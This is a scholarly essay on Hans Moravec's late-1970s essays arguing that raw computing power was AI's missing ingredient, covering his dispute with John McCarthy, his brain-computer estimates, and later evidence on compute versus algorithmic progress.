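# Hans Moravec's essays of 1976–1979 on computing power and machines as humanity's successors

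## The essays and the laboratory they came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote several versions of one long argument about artificial intelligence (AI) while he was a doctoral student at Stanford University in the late 1970s. He argued that AI had stalled mainly because researchers' computers were far too weak, that a machine with the computing power of a human brain could become affordable in about ten years, and that such machines would then outgrow humanity and inherit its civilization. He thought people should on the whole be glad of this. For those who were not, he described an operation that would move a human mind into a computer. The first surviving version is a technical draft for colleagues. Later versions reached science fiction readers, and in 1988 he published the argument as a book, *Mind Children*.

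### A student, a robot and an adviser

Moravec was born in Austria and grew up in Montreal. He built his first robot at ten, out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. According to his *Biography*, he was a research assistant at the Stanford AI Laboratory from 1971 to 1980, working on graphics, computer systems and space travel as well as a mobile robot.

He had chosen Stanford largely for that robot, the Cart. His doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), recounts its unhappy history. Mechanical engineers at Stanford built the Cart in the early 1960s under a NASA contract, to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon with a signal delay of two and a half seconds. The AI laboratory took it over free of charge, without its electronics. One student spent more than two years on a radio link and a program that sometimes kept the Cart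 on a white line. The next student rebuilt the controls, after which one command in three sent it the wrong way. Moravec got the steering to work and took the Cart on what he called joy rides, until in 1973 he drove it off a ramp and battery acid ran into the electronics. He lost nine months to the broken video transmitter. McCarthy, the head of the laboratory, finally agreed to buy a new one for about $4,000, provided Moravec first showed that he could do computer vision. Moravec wrote a proposal to get out of this predicament, *The Cart Project* (1974), in which he described himself as seemingly the only person apart from McCarthy with an active interest in an automatic car.

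John McCarthy, who advised Moravec's thesis with Tom Binford, had founded the laboratory and invented Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. He worked on programs that reason. The Stanford AI Laboratory's *External Publications* (1979) includes a paper of his on the theory of knowledge and another on representing programs in formal logic. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent, and that work on vision persuaded Moravec of the opposite.

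Long waits for his program to run persuaded Moravec that computing power mattered. The Cart's only sensor was a television camera, whose picture the computer turned into a grid of about 256 by 256 numbers, as Moravec explains in the thesis. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reports that his program needed several minutes for each picture. To find out whether a change had improved the program, he had to run it on tens of pictures, which took hours. Many of the ideas he most wanted to try would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, so each test would have taken days or weeks. The finished Cart of 1979 tracked a few dozen object corners and took about five hours to cross an obstacle course, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. Moravec and his adviser were each generalizing from the problem they were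 working on, and Moravec's required more computation.

### The PDP-10 and the AI of 1978

The machine was a PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation. It had been the standard computer of AI laboratories for about ten years, partly because its designers had planned for time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. The older KA model cost about half a million dollars new and ran at up to about one million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. MIPS is a crude measure of speed because an instruction on one computer can do more work than an instruction on another. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of the machine.

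The largest scientific computers, which physicists and chemists used heavily, were about 100 times as fast as the KA and sold for around $10 million. Moravec was annoyed that AI researchers had settled for slower machines than they could have had. He called what they lacked "raw power", the amount of computation a machine can do per second whatever program it runs.

Moravec thought the field had made some progress. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, by then 20 years old, occasionally beat champions. Chess programs played at a good amateur level, and in March 1977 one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong amateurs. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) adds an August 1978 match in which the Northwestern program won one game and drew another against David Levy, an international master (Moravec calls him a grandmaster) who had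 bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within a decade. Levy won the match, and so the bet, but by a smaller margin than he had expected. The program ran on a 14 MIPS computer, to which Moravec attributed much of its success.

Outside games, a ten-year effort at MIT had produced MACSYMA, a program that did symbolic algebra and calculus, in many ways better than people experienced in those fields. Other programs could follow typed English with a restricted grammar and vocabulary, or recognize spoken commands from a repertoire of a hundred words. Moravec's example of success in vision was a program that could tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. In his view, computers did worst at seeing, hearing and common sense, which come to people without effort.

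### The versions and their dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says he first wrote up the argument in 1974, with a chart of falling transistor prices. His *Publications* lists two informal reports from that year, the Cart proposal of May and "Locomotion, Vision and Intelligence" of June. The second seems more likely to contain the argument, but its title alone is weak evidence.

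The earliest version whose text can be dated with confidence is Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dated 12 May 1976. His list of publications puts it in May 1975, but that must be a slip, because the paper cites magazine articles from the first three months of 1976. McCarthy's page of mostly skeptical remarks, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), also supports the 1976 date, since it is in a computer file dated 29 May 1976. The paper also cites an IBM report of June 1976. Moravec may have cited the report before it came out, or retouched his text afterwards.

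Nearly half of the 1976 paper is engineering. After three sections on animal intelligence, brains compared with computers, and prices, Moravec explains how to make a very large number of small processors work as one machine. He proposes a sorting network, adapted from a design by the engineer K. E. Batcher. Every processor sends a message at the same moment, the network sorts the messages by destination and priority, and each processor receives the most urgent message addressed to it. The network's cost per processor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so even with a million processors the wiring need not cost more than the processors do. Another section covers how to program such a machine. In 1978 Moravec still described the paper as a Stanford memo "to be published", but in his own list it appears among the informal reports. The network design was published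 separately in *IEEE Transactions on Computers* in October 1979.

The popular essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, has two dates at its head, 21 July 1976 and 1978. The surviving text is the later one, since it mentions a chess result from March 1977. The 1977 version, Moravec (1977) in *Intelligent Machines*, is dated 3 September, and he describes it as an amalgam of the 1976 paper and the popular essay. The magazine *Analog*, which printed science fiction alongside articles on science, bought the popular essay in 1978 and published it in February 1979, in volume 99, number 2, on pages 59 to 84. Moravec's list and that of the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, where he worked from 1980, agree on these publication details. The Stanford laboratory's May 1979 list of its members' publications omits the *Analog* essay, though it includes McCarthy's encyclopedia articles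 and a paper by Moravec on cables in orbit.

The last of the group, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, is a version rewritten for readers interested in settling space. It has a 1978 copyright date and mentions the Levy match, so Moravec must have finished it after August of that year. It came out only in January 1982, in the second volume of Jerry Pournelle's anthology *The Endless Frontier* (pages 374 to 397). The Robotics Institute's record gives the same details (Moravec 1982). The first volume, of November 1979, contains a different piece by Moravec, "Cable Cars in the Sky". Moravec had already moved his dates back in the space essay, so he had probably given up the ten-year forecast before *Analog* published it in February 1979, even though the space essay was printed later.

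The four surviving texts share much of their wording and differ mainly in what surrounds the common core.

| | 1976 paper | 1977 version | Analog essay | Space essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence in animals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, shortened |
| Brains compared with computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falling price of computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with later dates |
| Design for linking many processors | Two sections | Two sections | One short section | None |
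| Complaint that AI neglects computing power | At the end | In the introduction | In the introduction | In passing |
| Machines as humanity's successors | None | Final section | Final section | At greater length |

### Two arguments under one title

The bottom row of the table matters most for understanding the essays. In the 1976 paper, Moravec asks only for bigger computers. In the last section, which he titled "Bombast", he attacks colleagues who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where they would first discover a few deep laws and building machines would then be trivial. He wonders where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Goddard and von Braun had begun by looking for the universal laws of rocket construction. He concludes that AI researchers should recognize their "desperate need for more computing, and do things about it".

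Moravec says nothing here about machines taking over from people, though he already makes some of the points that lead to the idea. He writes that human culture develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution does, and that clumsy early programs would help to improve themselves. In the popular versions he concludes that intelligent machines are the last step in a revolution in the nature of life, after which cultural and technological evolution may replace the DNA-based kind altogether. He had certainly reached that conclusion by September 1977, when he announced it in the introduction to the 1977 version. It may go back to the popular essay of July 1976, but we can't tell from the 1978 revision.

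Moravec's hardware argument and his succession argument can fail independently. If a brain does a thousand times more computing than he believed, his forecast is wrong by many years, but his reasons for expecting machines to win out are unaffected. These include that machines cost less to make and maintain and can operate in space without elaborate support. A reader could also accept all his hardware figures and still doubt that computers as powerful as a brain would displace humans. Moravec partly acknowledges this gap in the Analog essay, where he opens the section on the future by asking the reader to suppose that his projections are correct and that software keeps pace.

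Moravec's later accounts of the hardware argument differ from the early texts in another way. In 1998 he wrote that the *Analog* article "implausibly called for someone to invest billions of dollars" in hardware for perhaps one humanlike machine. In 2004 he described the 1974 plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years. The texts of 1976 and 1978 contain no such call. In them, Moravec priced a small computer, somewhat weaker than the KA, at $1,000 and estimated that a million of these would equal a brain. A million would then have cost a billion dollars, which may explain the later memory. But Moravec proposed letting prices fall, and wrote that in ten years a million dollars should buy the equivalent of all million machines. Perhaps the 1974 write-up did ask for billions and he later confused it with the article. *Analog*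 may also have printed something other than the 1978 manuscript, though an added request for billions would not fit well with the manuscript's arithmetic.

The 2004 remark that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at 1 MIPS from the 1950s until about 1990 is another simplification. Moravec wrote in the Analog essay that the KA was the standard "until very recently", and in his 1976 comments McCarthy already took into account a newer model, the KL-10, which was five times as fast. The essays are the better source for what Moravec argued in the 1970s.

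One phrase in them needs care throughout. "Human equivalence" can mean a computer with as much computing power as a human brain, which is the hardware sense, or a machine that thinks as well as a person, which is the full sense. Moravec's million dollars buys only the first. With the two senses apart, his case comes down to seven claims, of which the first four are in the 1976 paper and the last three only in the popular versions:

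1. AI is making poor progress mainly for want of raw power.
2. Brains and computers can go on one scale, and on that scale a brain is worth about a million PDP-10s.
3. Prices are falling fast enough to make human equivalence in the hardware sense affordable in about ten years.
4. Once researchers have the hardware, the programs will follow before long, and with them human equivalence in the full sense.
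5. Machines of that kind will outcompete and outnumber human beings, first of all in space.
6. People have good reason to welcome them as heirs.
7. Anyone who would rather not be left behind could, in principle, have their mind transferred into a machine.

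## Computing power as the missing ingredient of intelligence

Moravec opened the 1976 paper by announcing that "an essential ingredient" was absent from many ideas about how to reach AI. The ingredient was raw power. But "essential" can mean more than one thing, and his sentences lend support to three different claims:

1. Power is necessary. No program, however clever, could think as well as a person on a machine as weak as the PDP-10.
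2. Power is sufficient. On a strong enough machine, the methods that AI researchers already had would produce human equivalence in the full sense.
3. More power is the fastest route. Other routes may exist, but researchers would arrive soonest on much stronger machines.

Moravec did not believe the first claim in its strict form. He thought it likely that a million logic gates of the newest kind, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could behave like a human nervous system while using no more electricity than a brain, but nobody had enough people or computers to design such a machine within the next few years. He went further in the Analog essay, writing that perhaps a single PDP-10, taken apart and with its components rewired for seeing, would be enough to match human vision. In both passages, computing power is a substitute for design effort. He estimated roughly that a program in interpreted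 Lisp needs 10 to 100 times as much computing as one in hand-written machine code, but is much easier to write.

The second claim rests mostly on a slogan, "With enough power anything will fly." Moravec was more careful elsewhere. In 1976 he called the shortage of computing power "a reason" for disappointing progress, and in the Analog essay he called it "a major reason." Both phrases allow for other reasons. He also listed software progress as a separate assumption, which he would not have needed if hardware were enough. He did expect programming to get easier, though, because big computers greatly help programmers.

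His conclusion is the third claim. He wrote that working out intelligent programs from theory is honorable science but "a slow way to get the job done". Researchers with enough computing power would get equally efficient and clever systems sooner, because machines would have done more of the work.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy answered all three claims, although he did not separate them either. He disputed that more computing power would be sufficient, writing that there was no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also disputed that it was necessary, because he thought present computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". But he conceded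 most of the third claim, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase.

McCarthy rejected two claims that Moravec made only loosely, and mostly accepted the one he argued for. They still disagreed about how a laboratory should use its money and people. A path to machine intelligence that includes a million-fold increase in computing power may also include several discoveries that nobody has made yet, and someone who thinks as McCarthy did will look for those discoveries first.

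### Octopuses, crows and aeroplanes

Moravec's first premise is that intelligence can't be very hard to build, because it evolved several times. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Everything more elaborate in the two brains evolved separately. Moravec describes an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film that finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It repeatedly probes the bowl and returns to its lair, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. About 300 million years ago, the ancestors of birds split from those of mammals. Most birds do better than all mammals except the higher primates on tests where an animal must learn a rule and then its reversal, and they use regions of the forebrain that mammals lack.

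Intelligence has appeared several times independently, which suggests that it was not a fluke, that many designs work, and that a search will find one without extraordinary luck.

Moravec also argued that designing a device in stages takes far fewer trials than searching for the best arrangement of its parts, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose a device has 100 parts and each can go in one of two ways. Trying every arrangement takes 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. An engineer who settles the parts in ten groups of ten needs ten times 2^10 trials, or about 10,000, plus another thousand or so to decide how the groups fit together. The resulting device wastes parts, however. Moravec doesn't spell out the connection with computing power, but it seems to be that engineers in a hurry produce wasteful designs, and wasteful designs need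 powerful machines.

McCarthy objected to what he took for an argument that AI should use neural nets because animals have them. Animal brains evolved, he wrote, and evolution could not produce every possible design. As he suspected, he had misread the passage, in which Moravec was only comparing nerve cells with hormones as carriers of signals inside an animal. McCarthy's point was that designers can build things evolution can't. Moravec's argument depends instead on designers being able to build whatever evolution can. He added this premise in the Analog essay, writing that it is not impossibly difficult to design something as good as a naturally evolved thing we find.

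The evidence doesn't fully support this addition. Evolution produced its designs through trial and error in enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec thinks engineers can do without such a search because human culture develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biology does. That is plainly true of ships and radios, but the question at issue is whether it is true of minds.

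Another of McCarthy's remarks supports Moravec's argument, probably unintentionally. Moravec had written that evolution made a technological civilization out of inanimate matter in only two billion years. McCarthy replied that evolution had apparently spent most of that time on the lower levels, perhaps on single cells before sex evolved. If so, the step from simple animals to clever ones was comparatively quick. The chart in Moravec's Analog essay has a longer time scale but fits this account, placing the first cells about 3.6 billion years ago and complex nerve centers only about 800 million years ago.

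The premise is weakest on how much the animals can do. An octopus that uncorks a bowl and a crow that recognizes seven objects without counting them are evidence that problem solving at that level evolves readily, but Moravec admits that only one species has developed a technological culture. He got round this partly by rating whales and elephants very highly, and he wrote in 1976 that modern man was "probably not" the most individually intelligent animal. McCarthy replied that modern man probably is. In the Analog essay, Moravec changed "probably" to "perhaps" and also toned down his conclusion. In 1976 the animals gave him great confidence that people could build intelligence "in short order", but in the later text he expected it to take about as long as other technological accomplishments.

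Moravec relies heavily on a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Moravec wrote that flying is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the attempts at human-powered flight in his own time. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and designers could then learn the finer points of lift and turbulence from aeroplanes that already flew, if badly.

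The history of flight is more complicated than this. In 1903 Langley tried a full-size machine with a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after years of work on gliders, wind-tunnel measurements and control. Human-powered flight succeeded in August 1977, when Paul MacCready's very large and very light *Gossamer Condor* won the prize for flying a figure-eight course. Moravec still used human-powered flight as an example of heartbreak in his 1978 text. Light engines did have to come before practical aeroplanes, which supports his argument. But the power needed for flight turned out to depend heavily on the quality of the design, and McCarthy believed something similar about thinking.

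### Brute force

McCarthy objected most sharply to one sentence, in which Moravec had written that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and that only the weakness of current machines made them impractical. A brute-force solution tries every possibility, or does every calculation, without looking for a shortcut. McCarthy shared "the general optimism" but called Moravec's statement "simply false". He added that, by Moravec's own figures, someone should already have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision on a single picture.

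Moravec gave no list of problems and no reference, so we have to guess which problems he meant. Chess is the case most favorable to his claim. A short program that examined every legal continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly, but it would never finish, even on a machine a million times as fast as a PDP-10. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a million-fold increase in speed lets a program look only about four moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. With the standard method of skipping lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, the gain is closer to eight moves. This extra depth helped a great deal in practice. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, handled chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* That is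 about three million times the speed of the KA. Chess therefore went roughly as Moravec would have hoped, through a deep but incomplete search guided by carefully tuned rules for judging positions.

To search through every possible answer, a program needs a test that recognizes a right one. Chess has checkmate, and a mathematical proof has rules for each step. But nobody in 1976 could write such a test for common sense, for example one that checked whether a program had understood a story or correctly described everything in a photograph of a street. By Moravec's own account, computers were worst at these tasks. McCarthy was right about the sentence as Moravec wrote it, with the word "most" in it. Moravec left the sentence unchanged in the Analog essay.

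Moravec's argument doesn't depend on it. He also claimed that more computing power would let researchers try rival schemes and see which worked best, and they could do this without already having a solution.

### The vehicle that took hours to test

The best evidence for that claim is Moravec's own robot, which he added to the Analog essay as a practical example of the trouble weak computers cause. The robot does not appear in the main argument of the 1976 paper.

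The program tracked objects from one picture to the next and estimated their distance from how far they seemed to shift as the vehicle moved. Moravec had written it to compute only what this required, but its tests still took hours. If each picture took three minutes and each test used thirty pictures, for example, a test would last an hour and a half. An idea that made the program ten times slower would lengthen the test to fifteen hours, and one that made it a hundred times slower, to more than six days.

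Some of the ideas Moravec had to give up were almost trivial to program. For instance, the vehicle took a picture every two feet because he lacked the computing power to process pictures taken much closer together. Closer spacing would have made objects easier to follow, and he was nearly certain that it would improve the results.

This is good evidence that more computing power speeds up research, since someone who can run fifty tests a month will learn more than someone who can run five. But it is weak evidence of how much power intelligence needs. Machines a hundred times as fast would have removed most of Moravec's difficulty, and they existed then but cost about $10 million each.

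Developers of today's largest AI systems have a similar complaint. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many improvements that look good in small experiments but not in large ones. Researchers can identify these only by paying for large experiments. Ho also has the impression that a project on the origins of AI progress, discussed below, ran its experiments at small scale because its members were short of computing power.

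Moravec expected the gains from more computing power to compound. Programmers could use compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that do a great deal of computation to make the resulting code efficient. Algebra systems such as MACSYMA would grow and speed up theoretical work. The improved tools would be inefficient "kludges" at first, but would then help to improve themselves. McCarthy did not object to this part.

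Compilers and other programming tools have long helped people build better ones. For Moravec's loop to run without people, programs would also have to do the research. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answered "Not yet". If that is right, the loop still needed people fifty years after he described it.

### Why so few colleagues agreed

Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was obvious, so he tried to explain why hardly anyone complained about it. In the early days of AI, he wrote, many people suspected that their machines were much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. Later, by his account, they avoided the subject, partly out of wishful thinking, partly because they felt nobody could do anything about it, and partly because they feared that raising it would make AI look impractical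 and lose the field its funding.

In the 1976 paper, Moravec also cited "scientific snobbery". He thought many of the most influential people in the field wanted to discover the laws of intelligence and disdained any suggestion that the problems were mainly ones of engineering, scale and complexity. In the Analog essay, he kept his points about wishful thinking and funding but left out the one about snobbery.

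Moravec made these claims about motives without naming or quoting anyone. McCarthy is a partial counterexample, because he was as influential as anyone in the field, had read the argument, and gave written reasons for rejecting parts of it. He did not comment on the accusation.

In the same passage, Moravec observed that computers had improved by a factor of ten every five years since the early days, but that results in AI were still "embarrassingly sparse". Over twenty years, that is a factor of 10,000. McCarthy could have replied that if so large an increase had achieved so little, computing power was probably not what the field lacked. Moravec would have answered that computers still needed to become a million times more powerful. But that answer works only if programs stay poor until computers are nearly powerful enough, and his own favorite example suggests otherwise, since chess programs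 had been getting steadily better on faster computers.

### Vision and speech as computers sped up

Twenty years later, Moravec reviewed the record of computer vision and matched what it could do with the speed of the computers it ran on.

| Computer speed | What vision programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated gray patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
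| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a space |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs on 10 MIPS machines had taken about an hour to pick objects out of a bin, so a machine a thousand times as fast should take about four seconds.

Speech and text recognition improved over the same period. According to the Analog essay, the best speech programs could recognize a hundred words. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits. Programs that could read most printed and typewritten text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS.

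This evidence supports the third claim fairly well, and it fits the observation that a vision researcher would be the first to notice a shortage of computing power. But it is not a controlled comparison. Moravec chose the examples himself, and he had been defending the thesis for over twenty years. Programmers also became more skilled over the same period, so later programs benefited from both faster machines and better ideas.

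Moravec's review describes how programs used the extra speed. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were small and hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, Moravec wrote, programs compare their input with a wide range of hypotheses, and they have so many adjustable parameters that learning programs set them better than overburdened programmers can. Text readers of the 1980s relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Programs running above 100 MIPS could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and later ones learned to read entirely from examples. The speech recognizer Sphinx II learned how words sound from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

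### Learning from data

In the 1976 paper, Moravec never suggests that a machine might acquire its abilities by adjusting itself to examples. He often mentions learning, but only in animals, and he likewise treats neural nets as something animals have. He writes that octopuses learn quickly, birds learn rules and reversals, elephants learn 500 commands, and mammals in general learn much of their behavior after birth. When he turns to machines, he discusses compilers, algebra, tree search and the simple operations of early vision. He designs versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol for a machine with many processors, and looks forward to programming it himself.

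The omission is a little surprising, because machine learning was not new. Frank Rosenblatt had trained simple artificial neural networks in the late 1950s. Samuel's checkers program, the first success listed in the Analog essay, was famous for improving its play through experience, but Moravec mentions only that it sometimes beat champions.

Moravec identified computing power as the scarce resource but did not describe the method that would eventually use most of it. This matters for his dispute with McCarthy, who had said that current ideas might not be enough, however powerful the machine. If those ideas are the ones in the 1976 paper, nobody has tested them with a billion times the computing power, because researchers used that power for other methods.

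Computer vision reached a turning point in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs match the examples. In that year's contest for naming the objects in photographs, their network, AlexNet, was wrong about 15% of the time when allowed five guesses, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

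AlexNet fits the third claim well, because its basic method was decades old. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the same general type of network to read handwritten digits. The biggest changes since then were faster hardware and a larger collection of labeled photographs. Neither Moravec nor McCarthy had discussed the amount of data as an ingredient of intelligence in 1976.

Better methods also mattered, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that isolate their effect. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network at its original size and trained it with modern techniques, which cut its error rate by 60%. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training computation, so better methods had halved the amount needed about every fifteen months.

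The same review includes a result from formal logic, McCarthy's own field. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so in that field twenty years of better ideas helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

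### Dividing the credit since 2012

Language models allow a closer accounting. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and researchers can estimate how much computing it took to train many of them. The usual starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and to the amount of text it learns from. Ho and colleagues use this one:

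L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in prediction, N is the number of adjustable connection strengths (parameters), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because texts are never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink smoothly. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer can also use the formula to estimate how much computing a given improvement will need.

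Of all the later evidence, this formula comes closest to supporting the second claim, that computing power is sufficient for intelligence. It lets a developer predict how much a method will improve with more computing power and text, without any change to the method itself. But the formula describes a method that already learns, and it predicts errors in guessing text, which are at best an indirect measure of intelligence.

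To separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues added terms for the passage of time to the formula and fitted it to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better training methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. The uncertainty is large. The first version of their paper put the halving time between 5 and 14 months with 95% confidence, and the published version, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put it between 2 and 22 months with 90% confidence. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the computing actually used grew about a million-fold. By a second calculation, 60 to 95% of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and the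 rest from better methods.

These figures favor Moravec, but they treat computing power and ideas as separate quantities that can be multiplied. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer, the kind of network that has dominated language models since 2017. Most of the improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9 times at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

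Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolated to the amounts of computing typical of 2017, the advantage was a factor of about 77. At 2023 amounts, the switch to early transformers alone gave a factor of 352, and all the improvements in methods together gave about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total came from two changes whose value depends on size, the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Epoch AI points out that these figures extrapolate from small experiments across some five further powers of ten.

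If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it makes little sense to divide the credit for progress between computing power and ideas, because the transformer was a modest improvement on a small machine and a huge one on a large machine. This gives some support to Moravec's complaint that researchers with weak computers would misjudge which ideas were good. It also supports McCarthy, because developers who had kept the older design would have needed hundreds of times as much computing by 2023 for the same result. A wrong idea can therefore use up a large part of any increase in power.

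*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds a weaker dependence on scale. It agrees that the advantages of transformers depend on large amounts of computing, as do those of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. But it attributes a large portion of the gains in language models to improvements that work at any scale, such as a better way of encoding each word's position in a sentence.

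Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at a broader test of ability, made up of difficult exam questions in many subjects. Using scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how far each score depended on computing power, release date and developer. They estimated that ten times the computing power would take a typical model from 50% to about 69% correct. For the best model of each period, computing power accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance. The computing power used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold in those two and a half years, while methods shared across the field improved by a factor of 7.5.

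Across all 809 models, including those further down the ranking, computing explained only about a third of the differences in score. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, rather low score fell by a factor of 50. The relative importance of power and ideas therefore depends on whether one asks how the best systems improved or how a given ability came to need less computing. Moravec was asking the first question, since he wanted machines to do things that no machine had done.

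Estimates of yearly growth leave the relative contributions of computing power and better methods uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5 times a year in the computing used for the largest models, and 2 to 6 times a year in the efficiency of methods. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for 47 to 70% of the combined growth. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a gain from better methods of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho now guesses that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50, which would make computing power the smaller contributor. He suspects that much of this fall comes from better training data, and less from better algorithms than his earlier work suggested.

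All these studies begin in 2012 or later and compare neural networks only with one another. They therefore leave out the largest change of ideas since 1976, from programs that people write to programs that learn from data. Including it in the division of credit would strengthen McCarthy's position, though nobody knows by how much.

The later record does least to settle the claim, put most boldly by McCarthy, that the computers of 1976 could have thought as well as a person with the right program. The main memory of a KA held about 9.4 million bits, enough for about 1.2 million parameters at eight bits each. The smallest networks in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had about 1.6 million. Nobody has got anything like human-level intelligence out of a program that small, and Ho and colleagues warn that their own trend is no compelling evidence that very small models could ever match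 much larger ones. But nobody has proved that such a program is impossible, and Moravec never needed to deny that it might exist. He only needed to doubt that people would find it before the hardware improved.

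## Measuring brains and computers on one scale

To say that a PDP-10 was a million times too weak, Moravec needed a way to measure computers and brains on one scale, and he devised two. For the vision estimate, he counted the operations that the human visual system performs on an image and timed a computer on the same work. For the other, he defined a new quantity, compute power, and calculated it for a PDP-10 and for a brain. He wrote in the Analog essay that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways. The two results agree less closely than that suggests, and in the space essay part of the agreement comes from an arithmetic error.

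### A thousand operations on every image

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects light, and its neurons perform simple operations on the image, such as detecting edges and motion. Vision programs perform much the same operations, so comparing the two gives a conversion rate between neurons and computer instructions. Moravec extended this rate to the rest of the visual system by assuming that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, computes as intensively as the retina.

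The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so Moravec treated each image as a million points. He took the cortex to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so each image goes through a thousand operations. The eye can process about ten images a second.

1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 whole-image operations a second

His example for the PDP-10 was a filter that subtracts from each point the average of its surroundings, which leaves mainly the edges. A tightly written program needed at least ten seconds to filter a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. The computer can do only one such operation at a time, so the visual system is faster by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

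Moravec then cut this to 100,000, because a program on a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, though it is a factor of 16.

The computer's side of this comparison has held up well. Ten seconds at a million instructions a second comes to about 150 instructions for each point, and in 1998 Moravec still allowed about 100 for each edge or motion detection. His figure for the depth of the cortex is much less certain. The human visual cortex is about two millimeters thick, and a thousandth of that is less than the width of a neuron's cell body. Moravec may have been thinking of the cortex's total volume, but he did not say so. If the true number of operations were 100 or 10,000, the result would change by a factor of ten.

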